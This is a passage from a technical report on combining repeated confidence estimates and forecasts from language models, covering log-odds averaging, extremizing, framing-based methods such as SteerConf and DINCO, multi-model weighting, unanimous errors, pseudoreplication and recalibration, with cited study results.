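Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts, so their result doesn't settle whether an average needs extremizing. The average of forecasts from ten separate searches could be too close to 50% even if each single forecast is not. Murphy came closer to testing this by fitting a correction to the combined forecasts of five Gemini 3.1 Pro runs, and found no clear overall gain. On market questions, the prompts included the market price, which already combines what many traders know, so extremizing may have had less to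 add. Another model, Kimi K2.5, did improve slightly in preliminary tests. A fixed exponent that suits one model can therefore make another's forecasts worse, and it is safer to fit the exponent to past questions for the system in use.

Murphy also tried the opposite correction, pulling the combined forecast towards 50% when the runs disagreed. When Murphy tuned this correction on questions with known outcomes, the best setting was no pull, so disagreement between runs was not in itself a good reason to make the forecast more cautious.

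In experiments on past events, separate searches also risk returning an article that reveals the outcome. Murphy filtered search results by date and had a second model check the remaining results. The second model flagged only 1.5% of these as containing later information, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. More runs mean more searches, and so more chances of a leak. A leaked outcome in one run would look like valuable separate information, and the experiment would overstate how much averaging helps real forecasts.

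### Mean, median and log-odds

Instead of averaging probabilities, a forecaster can average their log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are

$$y = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. After averaging, one converts the result back with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*y*</sup>). If five runs give 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 98%, the median is 70%, the mean is 73.6% and the log-odds average is 79.8%.

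The methods differ mainly in how they treat the 98%. The median would be the same if that forecast had been 76%. Its effect on the mean depends on its distance from the others in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, moving from 75% to 98% is a much bigger step than moving from 60% to 75%, so the 98% has more influence than it does in the mean. A single forecast of exactly 100% would make the log-odds average 100% unless another forecast was 0%. Murphy's system prevents this by keeping submitted forecasts between 2% and 98%.

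Whether an extreme run should get more weight depends on why it is extreme. The median is the best protection against an error such as a misread date, but it discards most of the useful information when the decisive fact turns up in only one run, as in the WorldAtlas case.

When the forecasts differ but all lie on the same side of 50%, averaging log-odds gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities. Averaging log-odds therefore acts as a mild form of extremizing that depends on how much the forecasts vary. If every forecast is 80%, both methods give 80%.

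The mean forecast's Brier score can't be worse than the average score of the runs, but the score of the log-odds average can be. For example, suppose two runs give forecasts of 70% and 99% for an event that doesn't happen. Their Brier scores average 0.74, where lower is better. The mean forecast of 84.5% scores 0.71, while the log-odds average of about 94% scores 0.88.

| Forecast | Squared error if the event doesn't happen | Squared error if it happens |
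|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 0.735 | 0.045 |
| Mean of the probabilities, 84.5% | 0.714 | 0.024 |
| Log-odds average, 93.8% | 0.880 | 0.004 |

The log-odds average does best if the event happens, but it does worse than picking one of the two forecasts at random if the event doesn't happen. The better choice is whichever is closer to the right probability, so the log-odds average would be preferable here only if the event's probability were above 89%.

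The guarantee fails because of the shape of the squared error. As a function of the probability, it is a curve that bends upwards everywhere, and for such curves the value at the average is never above the average of the values. As a function of the log-odds, it changes direction. For an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is *p*², and differentiating it twice with respect to *y* gives

$$\frac{d^2(p^2)}{dy^2} = 2p^2(1-p)(2-3p)$$

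This is positive when *p* is below two thirds and negative when it is above. The formula does not support Murphy's placement of the change at 50%, where probability rises fastest with log-odds. The guarantee therefore holds as long as every run misses the outcome by less than 67 percentage points, but it can fail when runs are confidently wrong, as in the table.

Under the log score, by contrast, averaging the runs' log-odds never gives a worse score than the runs get on average. The score is −ln *p* when the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) when it doesn't. In terms of the log-odds *y*, these are ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*y*</sup>) and ln(1 + *e*<sup>*y*</sup>), which both curve upwards everywhere. Averaging probabilities also never gives a worse log score than the runs get on average.

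The median has no such guarantee, even for the Brier score. If three runs give 90%, 90% and 10% for an event that doesn't happen, their squared errors average 0.54, but the median's squared error is 0.81. The improvements that Turtel and colleagues found with medians are therefore an empirical result, whereas an improvement from the mean would have followed from arithmetic.

In Murphy's tests on 400 questions, the score improved as the number of averaged runs increased. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities gave a small further gain, but not consistently. It was also less affected by failed runs, which the system recorded as 50%. If four runs say 95% and one fails, averaging probabilities gives 86%, while averaging log-odds gives 91%. Leaving out the failed run would avoid the problem with either method.

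A model can also read the arguments from all the runs and decide on a final forecast. Alur and colleagues found that this was substantially less accurate than taking the plain mean, because the model gave too much weight to outlying opinions. They had more success with a supervisor that looked for disagreements and ran new searches to resolve them, but when Murphy tried a version of that method on ForecastBench, it did worse than the mean.

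Training a model to revise forecasts may work better than averaging them. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model on past outcomes to revise one forecast after reading the probabilities and reasoning from ten runs on the same question. Its Brier score was 0.1382, compared with 0.1417 for the mean of the ten. The difference is small, and part of it may come from recalibration that the model learned during training.

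## Making repeated estimates less alike

Repeated estimates share most of their error, so it seems sensible to make them differ by changing the prompt or using another model. Researchers had the same aim when they told people to assume that their first answer was wrong. Such a change helps only if it cancels more error than it adds, because a change that lowers the error correlation can also make the new estimate worse.

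Suppose two estimates have no mean bias, root mean squared errors of *s*₁ and *s*₂, and an error correlation of *r*. The mean squared error of their average is

$$\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2r\,s_1 s_2}{4}$$

In the table, the first estimate always has a typical error of 20 percentage points.

| Second estimate | Its error | Correlation | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 20 points | 0.9 | 19.5 points |
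| New prompt, slightly worse | 24 points | 0.5 | 19.1 points |
| New prompt, much worse | 30 points | 0.5 | 21.8 points |

The slightly worse prompt is more useful than a plain repeat, but the much worse one makes the average less accurate than the first estimate alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the average beats the first estimate only if the second estimate's error is less than 30% larger, and at 0.9 that limit falls to 5%.

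Giving the worse estimate less weight can rescue it. The best weight for the second estimate is

$$w = \frac{s_1^2 - r\,s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r\,s_1 s_2}$$

In the last row, the best weight for the second estimate is 0.14, which lowers the error to 19.6 points. If *r* is greater than *s*₁/*s*₂, the best weight is negative. The second estimate then mostly repeats the first one's errors on a larger scale, so subtracting some of it cancels part of those errors.

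A new prompt can also change the mean bias. If one prompt gives estimates that are 20 points too high on average and another gives estimates 10 points too low, their average is 5 points too high. Repeating the same prompt for a fixed answer can't change the mean bias.

### Cautious and confident framings

Light rewording usually changes stated confidence very little, so *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses much blunter instructions. It asks the model for an answer and a confidence figure five times per question, with prompts that range from "very cautious" to "very confident". The most cautious prompt tells the model to give low confidence on almost all answers, and the most confident one asks for the opposite.

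To combine the replies, they multiply the mean confidence *μ* by the agreement share *A* and by a factor that shrinks as the standard deviation *σ* of the five figures grows:

$$c = \mu \times A \times \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

If the five figures are 40%, 85%, 90%, 90% and 95%, and four of the five answers agree, the mean is 80%, the agreement share is 0.8 and the last factor is about 0.8. Multiplying the three gives about 51%.

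Neither factor can exceed 1, so the formula can only lower the mean. The framings lower it too, because the cautious prompts reduce confidence more than the confident ones raise it. On seven sets of questions, the very cautious prompt reduced GPT-3.5's mean confidence by 15 to 26 points, while the very confident prompt changed it by between −1 and +5. As a result, the plain mean of the five framings was 3 to 6 points below the neutral prompt's confidence. Much of the method's effect is a general reduction in confidence, which helps overconfident models.

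The table shows averages over five sets of questions, with the models writing out their reasoning first.

| | ECE, GPT-3.5 | ECE, LLaMA 3 | AUROC, GPT-3.5 | AUROC, LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Agreement over five plain repeats | 0.187 | 0.139 | 0.730 | 0.652 |
| Five framings combined | 0.117 | 0.075 | 0.754 | 0.745 |

Calibration and discrimination improved against both baselines. The GPT-3.5 comparison is less reliable because Zhou and colleagues report two different single-reply ECEs for the same mathematics questions, 0.101 and 0.203. The method sometimes made calibration worse. When LLaMA 3 answered without written reasoning, its ECE rose from 0.150 to 0.265 on business ethics and from 0.266 to 0.293 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

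*DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) also reports the plain mean of the same five framed replies, which helps to separate the effect of the framings from that of the formula. The DirEAG method itself uses questions with known answers to learn how much to trust each framing, and then recalibrates the result. The table averages the paper's results for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and for Mistral-7B on two of them.

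| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 62% | 0.355 | 0.618 | 0.354 |
| Agreement over five plain repeats | 70% | 0.113 | 0.778 | 0.154 |
| Five framings, plain mean | 72% | 0.080 | 0.833 | 0.130 |
| Five framings, SteerConf formula | 63% | 0.070 | 0.859 | 0.137 |
| Five framings, DirEAG | 71% | 0.040 | 0.840 | 0.121 |

The plain mean accounts for most of the improvement over a single reply. SteerConf's formula improves calibration and discrimination a little further but lowers accuracy by nine points, because it tends to choose an answer from one of the more cautious prompts when the combined confidence is low. A majority vote avoids most of this loss. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 61.4% to 66.8%, while ECE rose only from 0.126 to 0.129.

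Neither experiment includes the most informative comparison, the mean stated confidence from five neutral prompts. Both use the agreement share as the baseline for plain repetition, so some of the benefit credited to the framings may come just from asking five times.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) independently tested SteerConf on three small models doing competition mathematics, with less favourable results. Compared with ordinary stated confidence, SteerConf lowered ECE from 0.351 to 0.243 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.195 for Qwen, but raised it from 0.149 to 0.463 for Llama. The Brier score got worse for all three. Llama had started with the lowest mean confidence, 45% against about 65% for the other two, so it was the model most likely to be hurt by a rule that only lowers confidence.

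### Asking about rival answers

A model may be too confident in an answer partly because it has just read that answer in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility and think it is strongest when the model knows little about the subject. For example, a model might give 60% confidence that an obscure actor was born in 1980 and, in a separate call, 60% confidence that the same actor was born in 1990.

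Their method, DINCO, uses such contradictions to estimate the bias:

1. The model answers the question and produces several rival answers.
2. In separate calls, it states its confidence in each answer without seeing the others.
3. A small language model compares the answers and gives less weight to rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer.
4. The confidence in the main answer is divided by the total for all the answers, unless the total is below 100%.
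5. The result is averaged with the agreement share from a separate set of samples.

Suppose the model's stated confidence is 90% for 1980, 60% for 1985 and 30% for 1990. Dividing by the total of 180% lowers the confidence in 1980 to 50%. Averaging repeats of the same request would have left it at about 90%.

The division works if the same factor *β* inflates every answer to a question. The stated confidence in answer *a* is then *βq<sub>a</sub>*, where *q<sub>a</sub>* is the confidence without the bias. Exactly one answer is right, so the *q<sub>a</sub>* add up to 1 and the stated figures add up to *β*:

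$$\frac{\beta q_a}{\sum_k \beta q_k} = q_a$$

The factor DINCO divides by can differ from question to question, so it can correct errors that a single recalibration rule would miss. DINCO also doesn't need questions with known answers. But it can't correct a bias towards one answer. If a model is 95% confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 5% confident that Canberra is, the total is already 100%, so dividing by it changes nothing.

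Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested four small models on 1,000 trivia questions. They gave each method that uses repeated calls a budget of ten. The table shows results averaged over the four models.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 0.303 | 0.748 | 0.298 |
| Ten answers with probabilities in one reply | 0.320 | 0.666 | 0.341 |
| Agreement share | 0.209 | 0.772 | 0.239 |
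| Confidence divided by the total | 0.188 | 0.824 | 0.215 |
| DINCO (division and agreement) | 0.106 | 0.833 | 0.177 |

DINCO improved calibration, discrimination and total error compared with both a single stated figure and the agreement share. For one Qwen model, DINCO with ten calls was better calibrated than the agreement share from 100 samples. The method needs its check for overlapping rivals. In a version that read the same model's confidence from its internal probabilities, division lowered ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 with the check, but without it ECE rose to 0.358 because answers with the same meaning counted as rivals.

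The results are weaker for users who can see only a model's text. On hard factual questions with GPT-4.1, the text-only version was better calibrated than the agreement share (ECE of 0.161 versus 0.220) but worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.605 versus 0.750). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) compares DINCO with a competing method that retrains the model slightly as it works. DINCO had the better AUROC on all four models but used about ten times as much compute. On a Gemma model, its ECE was 0.408, worse than the 0.256 of plain stated confidence. This was partly because the search DINCO uses to find rival answers also chose less accurate main answers.

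The separate calls matter because a model that sees all the candidates together can adjust its figures to add up to 100%, and the total then can't be used to measure its bias. In the trivia test, listing ten answers in one reply did worse on all three measures than stating a single confidence. Joint lists have done better on multiple-choice questions, where the prompt supplies all the options.

### Several estimates in one reply

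When a model gives several estimates of the *same* probability in one reply, they aren't separate samples, because the model sees the earlier estimates when it produces the later ones. An unusually high first estimate can pull the later ones up, or prompt the model to balance it with a low one. The spread of the estimates therefore doesn't measure sampling noise, and the formula for effective sample size doesn't apply.

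The instructions can also create the spread between estimates. In a small pilot, Jhang had GPT-4o-mini estimate probabilities using whole numbers from 0 to 7. Requiring five different numbers raised the mean error from 6.1 to 14.1 percentage points. This is unsurprising because even the five lowest numbers, 0 to 4, have an unweighted mean of 2, or 29% of the scale, so averaging them equally can't give a probability of 5%.

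Jhang also tested problems whose correct answer can be calculated. A typical problem gives the share of people who have a condition and the error rates of a test, and the task is to find the probability that someone who tests positive has the condition. If 10% have it, and the test is positive for 90% of those who do and 10% of those who don't, the answer is 50%. The table shows mean errors, in percentage points, from a pilot with only four problems per cell.

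| Format | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 10.9 | 29.9 |
| Five weighted estimates | 19.3 | 18.3 |
| One estimate, then five in ascending order | 7.3 | 14.8 |

Listing five estimates made one model much worse and the other much better. Committing to a single estimate before writing the list helped both, which suggests that the order of the reply matters more than the number of estimates in it.

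A larger experiment tested the effect of asking the model for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Asking for weights, rather than for five estimates without them, raised the error on the probability problems by 2.75 points. On problems that described the same facts as either success rates or failure rates, it raised the error by 2.05 points and widened the gap between the two versions by 3.88 points. The harm came from asking for the weights, since using them instead of a plain mean on the same lists changed these figures by less than 0.07 points.

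Jhang ran 45 preregistered tests across five newer model configurations, and some of these tests compared a five-estimate reply with a single figure. Only one result clearly exceeded the smallest effect Jhang had set in advance as important, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, its answers were 10.7 points further from 100% with five estimates than with one. Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers were about 4 points closer.

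*Hearsay or Fact?*, a companion study by Jhang, suggests why the results vary. Using five weighted estimates reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 configurations, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. In most configurations, confidence also changed less in response to new information. Moving estimates away from 0% and 100% helps when a model uses those values too often, but hurts when its certainty is justified. Neither study measures calibration or discrimination on questions of fact, so the improvements and losses here are in total error or consistency.

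### Different models

Another model has different weights and often different training data, so it may not repeat the first model's mistakes. Douven asked 15 models for the probabilities of 254 events from a prediction market, without letting them search the web. The main test used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes.

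This precaution narrowed the gap between the small and larger models. On the original 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than that of ten larger commercial models. On the 94 clean questions, the difference was 8.9%. Much of the larger models' apparent skill was probably memory, so a team chosen on old questions could include a model because it had memorised their outcomes.

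The table gives the results on the clean questions. Douven fitted the two learned rules to 160 earlier questions.

| Combination of 15 models | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 | – |
| Plain mean | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Logistic regression (learned weights) | 0.241 | 0.633 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 |

The plain mean was no better than chance at separating events that happened from those that didn't, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Learned weights reduced the score by 0.072, but always forecasting 50% would have reduced it by 0.063, so most of the gain could have come from less extreme forecasts. Some of it must have come from elsewhere, because the weights also raised AUROC from 0.498 to 0.633, which no adjustment that preserved the mean's ranking of events could have done. Douven doesn't report ECE, so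 the demonstrated improvements are in discrimination and total error.

The weights followed the principle in the two-estimate calculation. Models whose errors differed more from the rest tended to get larger weights, positive or negative (a rank correlation of 0.48), while individual accuracy was almost unrelated to the size of the weight (−0.08). Nine of the 15 weights were negative. But logistic regression's advantage over the plain mean is uncertain with only 94 questions. It beat the mean on only 46 of them, so its better score came from large gains on a minority of questions.

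Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had much more data, with forecasts from 70 model configurations on ForecastBench. They sorted the configurations into 16 overlapping groups, and in each group every member had answered the same set of more than 1,000 questions. In each group they set aside the most accurate model and combined the others in pairs, 1,121 in all. Their learned rule multiplies each forecast by a weight of zero or more and adds the results. The weights don't have to sum to 1, so the rule can also lower or raise the forecasts overall.

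| Share of pairs | Plain mean | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| At least as accurate as both members | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| At least as accurate as the group's best model | 6.2% | 28.1% |

So the plain mean was less accurate than the better member alone for about a third of the pairs, as in the last row of the two-estimate table. Learned weights usually prevented this. They also helped calibration, giving 68.9% of the pairs an ECE at least as good as that of the group's most accurate model. Peng and colleagues don't report discrimination separately.

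In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models, combined with learned weights, matched or beat the best model. That figure overstates how well the method works, because the best of about 70 pairs per group was chosen after the outcomes were known. The random split between training and test data may also have helped the learned weights, since parts of the same question could fall on both sides. Larger combinations did little better, succeeding in 12, 11 and 11 groups with three, four and five models.

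The baselines in both studies are single forecasts or other ways of combining the same models. Neither study compares one run from each of two models with two runs of the better model, which is the choice for a user who can make only two calls.

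## When an average gives false reassurance and how to check

A confidence averaged over many replies changes little when the exercise is repeated. This stability can make it look more reliable than it is, because a model that makes the same mistake every time also gives stable figures. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five models reasoning questions with known answers. When they repeated the test five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time, and the stated confidence was nearly identical. Yet all five models were overconfident by 20 to 60 percentage points.

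A model's overconfidence can also make its users more overconfident. In another experiment by Sun and colleagues, people answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Their overconfidence rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw its stated confidence, with no significant further gain in accuracy. An average with a small margin of error might be even more persuasive, though the experiment didn't test one.

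### Errors that every reply repeats

Meyer and colleagues gave 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and dropped one because its answer was disputed. Each model answered once and stated its confidence, then answered three more times. DeepSeek was wrong on nine of the remaining 99 questions and Sonnet on eight. On four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's, all three new replies repeated the wrong answer.

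The table compares the confidence from the first reply, the share of new replies that agreed with that reply, and the average of the two.

| | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, stated confidence | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek, agreement | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek, equal mix | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.973 |
| Sonnet, stated confidence | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Sonnet, agreement | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |
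| Sonnet, equal mix | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.926 |

Agreement did worst on every measure, partly because three replies allow only four possible values. Combining it with stated confidence brought no reliable gain. The 95% interval for the change in Brier score ran from −0.021 to +0.016 for DeepSeek and from −0.005 to +0.045 for Sonnet. Del and colleagues found a clear benefit from a similar combination on about 13,600 questions, and Meyer and colleagues' test is too small to contradict that result.

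The study is also too small to show how common unanimous errors are. By the usual binomial calculation, four out of nine is compatible with a true share from 14% to 79%, and two out of eight with one from 3% to 65%. The study does show that such errors still happen with recent models and easy questions.

Repeated replies can also share the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask about the same fixed answers, confidence changed by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% confidence cut-off only because the prompt had changed.

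The same problem appears in much larger samples on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 replies collected by 53 people on a graduate course, with 50 replies to each question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its replies in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies agreed and at most 30% were right for everyone who tested it. The participants wrote their own prompts, so these errors persisted across different wordings.

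GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar result: 36% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding acknowledges that some of the apparent errors may be faults in the answer key. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, although the uncertainty was large because the test used only 48 questions.

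Ding also averaged ten stated confidence estimates for each of 50 GPQA questions, which is close to the procedure this report examines. The averages had an ECE of 0.32, so they were not well calibrated. The test used GPT-4.1-mini and obtained usable estimates on only 39 questions. Ding did not report the ECE of single estimates, so the test can't show how much averaging helped.

Replies can be unanimously wrong even when they are independent. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time, ten independent replies will all give that answer about 60% of the time. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They used some runs to estimate how often a model gave each answer to each question, then simulated independent replies for another run. For five open models, the simulation reproduced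 essentially all the agreement seen when the majority was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement on GPQA and less on competition mathematics.

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers less common but more similar to each other. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by 13 points. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most replies were wrong from 37% to 14%. The remaining errors are harder to notice because the replies disagree less.

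*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if 15 random replies all repeat it. According to Althoubi, a common measure of disagreement between replies detected these errors with an AUROC of only 0.46, compared with 0.88 for other errors. Questions that produce these errors resemble the "wicked" ones that mislead most people, and drawing more replies doesn't show which questions they are.

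### A small standard error

The standard error of an average estimates how much the average would vary if someone drew a new set of replies. For *n* independent replies to one question, with standard deviation *s*, it is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a model gives 100 confidence figures for each question, and they average 92% with a standard deviation of 4 points, but it answers such questions correctly only 70% of the time. The standard error is 0.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 91.2% to 92.8%. That interval correctly describes where the average would settle after endless repeats, but the average is still 22 points above the model's accuracy. With 10,000 replies, the interval would be ten times narrower but centred on the same wrong figure.

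Repeated replies can also make a measured accuracy look too precise. If a model answers 50 questions 100 times each and 70% of the 5,000 replies are correct, treating the replies as independent gives a standard error of 0.65 percentage points. But if the model always gets the same 35 questions right and the other 15 wrong, the repeats add no information about how it would do on new questions, and the correct standard error is 6.5 points.

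Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines as treating dependent observations as independent. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives an extreme case in which each of two models gives the same results on every rerun. The reruns add no evidence about which model is better, but with enough of them, a test that counts each one as new evidence can make a small difference look highly statistically significant.

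In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. The intervals from pooling all the runs were typically about half as wide as they should have been for predicting scores on new problems. Even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model.

### Confidence in the model's own next reply

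A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated to how often it repeats an answer but poorly calibrated to how often that answer is correct. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They ran each of 12 task designs three times. The designs differed in whether the model labelled tweets singly or six at a time, how it received the two labelling tasks, and whether it had to state its confidence.

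They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) against four standards for the six designs that included confidence estimates, so the same label could count as right by one standard and wrong by another.

| A label counts as right if it matches | ECE, offensive language | ECE, hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in another run | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| The same model with another task design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
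| One human's label | 0.218 | 0.163 |
| The majority of human labels | 0.160 | 0.111 |

For offensive language, the calibration error was more than twice as large when measured against the human majority as when measured against another run of the same model. The difference was smaller for hate speech. People often disagree about what is offensive, so some error against a single person's label is unavoidable, and even the majority's label isn't objectively true. But the results show why a model's own repeated answers can't be treated as the correct ones. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital with 100% confidence would have no calibration error when measured against its own answers. Coherence between related forecasts can also mislead, since averaging improved coherence far more than it improved accuracy.

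The task design also affected the models' confidence. Presenting six tweets at once instead of one at a time lowered their mean confidence about offensive language by 6.6 points.

### A lower ECE that recalibration could also give

Averaging can lower ECE just by reducing the scatter in confidence estimates. For example, a model might answer 70% of questions correctly but state 55% or 95% confidence with equal probability, whether or not it is right. The gaps are 15 and 25 points, so the ECE of single replies is 0.20. Averaging many replies gives about 75% on every question, which lowers the ECE to 0.05. But AUROC stays at 0.5, because the average is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Replacing every estimate with 70% would reduce the ECE to zero without repeated replies. Averaging leaves a 5-point gap because it doesn't change the overall mean.

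A fairer comparison is therefore with one recalibrated reply. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to questions with known answers and converts a stated confidence with log-odds *y* into

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,y+b)}}$$

The number *a* stretches or shrinks the log-odds, as the exponent does in extremizing, while *b* shifts them all in one direction. If *a* is positive, the answers keep their order, so AUROC doesn't change. The fitted *a* was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

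*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports this comparison for forecasts of real events.

| | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one forecast | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, average of three | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one recalibrated forecast | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one forecast | 0.157 | 0.119 | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, average of ten | 0.151 | 0.099 | 0.669 |
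| Llama 3.3 70B, one recalibrated forecast | 0.139 | 0.051 | 0.655 |

Recalibrating one forecast reduced ECE far more than averaging did and gave a better Brier score, but only averaging improved discrimination. For a third model, Qwen3-32B, the average of ten forecasts had almost the same Brier score as one recalibrated forecast (0.143 against 0.142). The average had the better AUROC (0.700 against 0.661), and the recalibrated forecast had the better ECE (0.079 against 0.097). Since the two methods fix different errors, they are worth trying together.

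Recalibrating after averaging works better than recalibrating before it. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) found, as expected from Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem, that calibrating each of several image classifiers did not make their average calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) calls the better order "pool-then-calibrate". In forecasting, Alur and colleagues also gained accuracy by applying Platt scaling after averaging. However, Yuan and colleagues' result with a fixed exponent shows that a correction borrowed from another system can do harm.

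Recalibration can also give false reassurance. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling and a similar method often reduced calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but the Brier scores stayed high. If the original confidence estimates contain little information about which answers are correct, the best fit has a slope *a* close to zero, and every answer gets roughly the same confidence, which doesn't help find errors.

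### Good overall scores that hide bad questions

Suppose a model's repeated confidence estimates average 95% on each of 100 questions. It gets 90 right, and on each of the other ten, every reply gives the same wrong answer. Its Brier score is 0.0925 and its ECE is 0.05, which both look good mainly because of the many easy questions. But anyone who accepts all answers with an average confidence above 90% would accept all ten errors.

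Majority voting can improve overall accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 replies from each of two small models to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Compared with a single reply, a majority vote over 64 replies raised accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for the Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the Llama model. But voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Qwen's largest drop on a single question was 47 percentage points.

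Voting over repeated replies lowers accuracy on a question when a wrong answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote over 64 replies is almost never right. Average accuracy can still rise, because large gains on a minority of questions can outweigh many such losses. Averaging probabilities for one fixed event can't make any question worse in this way, because the Brier identity applies to every question separately. But it can leave a large error almost unchanged on the questions where a user most needs a warning.

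### Collecting the test data

Whether averaging helps a model depends on the model's errors, so the only reliable check is to test it on labelled questions like those it will be used to answer. A test on easier questions can mislead. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

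The answer key also needs checking. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, automatic scoring marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers as wrong. The researchers inspected these, accepted four as correct and excluded one question, which left nine errors. They inspected only the answers marked wrong, so they could have missed wrong answers marked right. A better check would also include a random sample of the answers marked right.

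To check, you can draw perhaps ten replies to each question, using the same model version, prompt and temperature as in actual use, and save every answer and confidence figure. Zhou and colleagues found in their programming tests that even two or three replies per question can give a first estimate of the noise. If the budget is limited, adding questions is usually more useful than adding replies per question.

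### Estimating noise and shared error

The noise is easy to estimate because it shows up as disagreement between replies. With *K* confidence figures *c<sub>jk</sub>* for each of *N* questions, and *c̄<sub>j</sub>* for their mean on question *j*, the estimated noise variance is

$$\hat{\sigma}_u^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(c_{jk}-\bar{c}_j)^2\right]$$

This requires every figure for a question to refer to the same answer or event. If the Brier score of the *K*-reply average is *B<sub>K</sub>*, the score after unlimited repeats would be about

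$$\hat{B}_\infty = B_K - \frac{\hat{\sigma}_u^2}{K}$$

The difference between the two is the most that further averaging could gain. In the example with figures around 92%, the noise variance is 0.0016. The expected Brier score is 0.2600 for one reply, 0.2586 for the average of ten, and 0.2584 for the average of unlimited replies.

Shared error is much harder to estimate, because each question has only one outcome. If a model's average confidence is 80% and the answer turns out to be wrong, the ideal figure might still have been 80%, since one in five such answers should be wrong, or it might have been 20%. A thousand more replies can't show which, because they add no new outcomes. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers group predictions of similar confidence, as ECE does.

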